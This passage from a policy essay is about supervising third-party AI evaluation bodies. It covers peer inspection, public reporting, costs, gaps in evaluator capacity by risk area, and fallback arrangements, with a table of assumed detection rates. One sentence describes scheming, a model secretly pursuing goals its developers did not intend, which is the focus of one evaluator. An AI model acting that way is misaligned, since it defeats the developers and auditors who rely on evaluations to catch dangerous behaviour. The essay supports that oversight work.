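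Peers may go easy on each other because they will be inspected in turn. They may also share the same blind spots, particularly in a field where most specialists know one another. The European joint teams reduced the risk of leniency by including the Commission. An AI team could include someone from outside the group of institutes, such as an academic who has published on faults in evaluations. National security may limit what foreign visitors can see, but they could still watch an assessment that used an open-weight model.

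Public reporting is another check on overseers. National authorities must report on their monitoring of device bodies at least once a year. The detailed report is confidential, but a summary is public, according to Advisera. An AI overseer could include in its summary the number of its assessors who had tested a current model in the past six months. Otherwise, an agency could lose all its technical staff and still report a full schedule of visits.

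Keeping such people is expensive. The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) budgeted $25,000 for the state's study of verification organisations. That is enough for some expert advice but not for a year of one specialist's time. When California's Senate Appropriations Committee examined a July 2025 version of AB 1405, the agency that would run the bill's register and complaints system estimated that they would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. That version required auditors to enrol and the agency to handle reports of misconduct, but it did not require anyone to test whether the auditors were competent.

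The estimate depends on several unknowns, such as the complexity of the software, and the bill has changed since. Even so, fees from evaluators are unlikely to be enough. If 20 auditors enrolled and had to cover the whole cost, each would pay $250,000 to $500,000 a year, which could drive out the small specialists the scheme needs. The PCAOB avoids this because public companies and brokers pay for it. A levy on frontier developers would work the same way and would be small compared with what they spend on training models.

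### When nobody can take over

The threat of withdrawal works only if the authority could carry it out. Hurel and colleagues describe a young field in which a few organisations have different specialities. Apollo Research concentrates on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR tests how well models carry out substantial general tasks, Irregular focuses on cybersecurity, and AVERI works on auditing. These are not the only organisations in the field, but if one of them lost its designation, the others could not easily take over its work.

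Demand is also rising quickly, since the six companies in the White House Accord all have until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. In California, business groups opposed AB 1405 partly because they thought there were too few qualified people.

Suppose developers need 30 cyber evaluations a year and each body can do 12. If there are four bodies, the authority could remove one and the other three could still do all the work, but if there are only three, removing one would leave six evaluations undone. The weakest of the three knows this too, and may put off hiring a specialist because it expects to keep its designation anyway.

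Medical device assessment has similar gaps. In 2024, 48 of the 49 notified bodies under the new law could assess software, but AgencyIQ found only four for radioactive implants and similar devices, and five for implanted drug pumps. Losing one of those four could delay treatment, while losing a software assessor would be an inconvenience. Barring one of the Big Four accounting firms would also disrupt much of the economy, because they audit companies that make up about 80% of the American stock market's value. An AI authority should count its evaluators by risk area, because a total of 15 might include only one that can test for biological weapons.

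Keeping a weak body because there is no replacement can also do harm, since its favourable reports can mislead people. The following table uses assumed rates: 20 out of every 100 models have a dangerous capability, a competent body finds 90% of those models, a body that has lost skills finds 40%, and both raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless models.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models found, out of 20 | Chance that a cleared model is dangerous |
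|---|---|---|
| Competent body | 18 | 3% |
| Weak body working alone | 8 | 14% |
| Weak body with a supervisor who catches half of what it misses | 14 | 7% |
| No body | 0 | 20%, with no report |

A weak evaluation body is better than none if everyone knows how weak it is. Otherwise, a developer or an authority may read its report as if it came from a competent body, and believe the risk is 3% when it is really 14%.

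Partial suspension can preserve most of the benefit. The authority would let the body keep looking for and reporting dangers, but forbid it to declare a model safe in the field where it had lost skills. In the example, the body would still find eight of the 20 dangerous models. The authority would have to make this limit obvious in the public register, since a developer would have an incentive to present "we found nothing" as a clearance.

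Supervised work is a better option but needs a second competent team. The supervisor would review the test plan, try some of the tasks independently and sign the report. Brundage and colleagues already expect specialist firms to work together under a lead auditor, so contracts for this should not be hard to write. But the supervisor's own evaluations would suffer, and a supervisor that competes with the body might be glad to find faults. A government institute would have less commercial interest in the outcome, but Britain's institute assessed only about 15 models a year, so it could not supervise everyone.

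An authority could also pay a reserve body to be ready to take over. A reserve with no work would lose its skills, so it would need a few real evaluations every year, perhaps as the second team on another body's job, and practice on new models between them. The authority would have to pay for this even in years when no body fails, but it could limit the expense by keeping reserves only in fields with one or two evaluators.

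A larger pool of auditors would make this easier. Brundage and colleagues suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could audit part-time. They also warn that small auditors may refuse the riskiest jobs if a lawsuit could ruin them, and propose limited legal protection for those who follow good practice. An authority could make that protection depend on a current designation in the relevant field. A body would then have a reason to keep up its skills even if it was the only one in its field and did not expect the authority to withdraw its designation.
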